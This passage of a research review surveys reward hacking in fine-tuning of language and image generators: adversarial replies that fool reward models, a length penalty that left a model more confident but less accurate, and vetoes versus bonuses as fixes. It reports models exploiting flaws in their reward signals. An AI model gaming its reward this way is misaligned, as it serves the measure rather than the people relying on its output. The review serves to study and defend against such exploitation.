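Here r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the other model's score, and λ is the weight on the second score. The attacks exposed weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt, another to replies with gibberish in the middle, and the third to replies without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks succeeded.

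Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary reply marked as better than an attack. After two rounds of this, language models tuned on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before reward hacking set in. Their best quality rose only slightly in a test with a gold reward model, and the whole process took three times as much computation.

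Mao and colleagues used a related idea for images, but kept correcting the reward model while the generator trained. Whenever generated images had a higher average PickScore than a set of reference images, the researchers trained PickScore to rate the references higher. The final generator scored about the same as ordinary Flow-GRPO on the original PickScore (22.78 against 22.82), and human evaluators preferred its image quality in 70.0% of comparisons.

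The paper also tests a reward that was not trained on human preferences. This reward is a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, and it is trained to tell reference images from generated ones. Evaluators preferred the tuned generator's images to the original generator's on aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and the GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69.

Mao and colleagues made the reference images with another generator, Qwen-Image, rather than using photographs, so some of the improvement may come from imitating its output. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning on the reference images did worse. Evaluators preferred the version trained with the classifier in more than 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality.

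*RealGen* (2025) comes closer to using real images. Its reward includes the probability that detectors assign to an image being real, and one of these detectors was trained on large collections of real and synthetic images. A generator could learn to exploit any weaknesses in a fixed detector, which is a reason to keep retraining the detector.

Real images can also enter through the KL penalty. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes a method called DDRL, which penalises

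KL(real data ‖ tuned generator)

The usual penalty is a KL divergence with the tuned generator as its first argument and the original generator as its second. DDRL's version becomes large if the tuned generator makes some kinds of real image very improbable, so it discourages loss of variety. In text, the same penalty is, up to a constant, the ordinary loss for training a language model to predict human-written text.

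Rewarding images for resembling reference images has no equally close counterpart in text. Bukharin and colleagues also used ordinary outputs as good examples, but those came from the language model before tuning. They help the reward model learn what to reject but don't set a higher standard, whereas Qwen-Image's pictures may have. Developers could reward text for sounding human, but a false answer can sound human too. Looking real matters more for pictures than sounding human does for text, except when people ask for a cartoon.

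### Penalising a known fault

If developers know what a reward model overrates, they can simply subtract points for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can go wrong with text. They tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a penalty on length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, and the experiment used four random seeds per setting, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy.

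Lamparth and colleagues conclude that suppressing one bias pushed the model toward another. Hedges take up tokens, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Some of the lost accuracy might simply come from the model leaving out useful reasoning to be brief.

They also prove that a fixed set of test replies can't reveal this kind of failure, because the same reward model and correction can succeed with one starting model and backfire with another even when every test score is identical. To detect it, developers have to tune a model, or at least run best-of-N, and measure what else changes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. For images, Mannering and colleagues' correction for attractive faces also lacks that evidence, because a lower correlation on existing images doesn't show what a generator would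 learn from the corrected score.

Ban and colleagues tested penalties by tuning an image generator. They examined 205 failures of their best FLUX.2-dev version and found two recurring faults: unrequested, garbled writing, and photorealistic pictures when the prompt called for an illustration. They built a detector for each. The photorealism detector compares the new image with the original generator's image for the same prompt, and it applies only if the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

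A detected fault cancels any positive preference reward. If z is the image's preference score, in standard deviations above the average, then

adjusted preference reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. Take a prompt for a storybook illustration and an image that looks like a photograph. Suppose its preference score is 1.5 and its faithfulness score is 0.4, for a total of 1.9. The detector sets v to 1, so the preference part becomes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and the total falls to 0.4.

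DiffusionNFT turns this total into a training weight, with 0.5 as the neutral value. If the average total for the prompt is 0.5 and the standard deviation across the batch is 1, the veto lowers the image's weight from 0.64 to 0.49, so training moves the generator very slightly away from the image instead of towards it.

The veto did much better than giving a bonus to images without the fault, with a win rate of 63.5% compared with 52.6%. The gap was larger with PickScore as the preference reward, at 57.1% compared with 41.9%. The veto also did better in both cases when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

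Ban and colleagues' explanation is that a bonus becomes a new target to exploit. A dull picture can earn it by containing no writing. Scaling probably makes this worse. If half the images in a batch have a fault and the bonus is scaled like the other rewards, every clean image gains one standard deviation. If only 5% have the fault, a flagged image drops 4.6 standard deviations below a clean one, so one false alarm can outweigh everything else about the picture. Under the veto, a false alarm removes only the image's positive preference reward. A bonus doesn't always fail, though. Hong and colleagues improved realism by adding ArtifactReward to other rewards.

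The veto did not improve FLUX.2-dev overall, since the version without it had won 64.2%. It seems to have replaced some failures with others. Of the 204 prompts on which the earlier version clearly lost to the original generator, 112 were no longer clear losses, but there were 142 new clear losses. That would fit a shift like the one Lamparth and colleagues describe, but it could also be chance. Retraining with a different random seed might also change which prompts the model loses, and Ban and colleagues used only one seed.

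### Averaging two models, and the live vote

Ban and colleagues averaged the weights of the two versions because they failed on different prompts. Tuning had changed only small added matrices (LoRA), so the combined generator takes half of each version's change. Its win rate was 66.0%, compared with 64.4% for averaging two checkpoints from a single run, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards. The advantage was clearer with PickScore, at 62.6% compared with 56.1%.

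Averaging generators doesn't fix poor rewards. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* averaged four generators, each trained on a single scorer. The averaged generator raised all four scores for 11.2% of images, slightly fewer than a single generator trained on the sum of the four scores.

In the final test, with visitors to Arena as judges, the version with the gated constraint reward scored 1,190, about 57 points above the original FLUX.2-dev. The veto and the averaging added another 12 points, which is within the margin of error. The total gain of 69 points implies a win rate of about 60%, between Gemini's 66.0% and GPT-5.4's 57.2%. Ideogram 4, tuned without a veto or averaging, gained about 20 points, which implies a win rate of 53%.

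This is the strongest human evidence for any of these remedies on images, but it applies to the recipe as a whole. Ban and colleagues report no live votes on the preference reward alone, constraints on every prompt, or the bonus, so the evidence for each component comes from model judges. The votes that trained the reward model also came from Arena's visitors, and other users might be harder to please.

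The study used Gemini both to choose the best checkpoint from each run and to score it on the same 1,000 prompts, which favours lucky results. Gemini models also wrote the checklists, so the judge may apply the same criteria for faithfulness. On 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2 that were not used to choose checkpoints, the averaged generator still won 60.1%. But adding the gated constraint reward to the preference and faithfulness rewards raised the win rate on those prompts by less than a point, from 55.6% to 56.3%. The study gives good evidence for combining preference and faithfulness rewards, but weaker evidence for the size of each later gain, because it used only two base generators and one seed.
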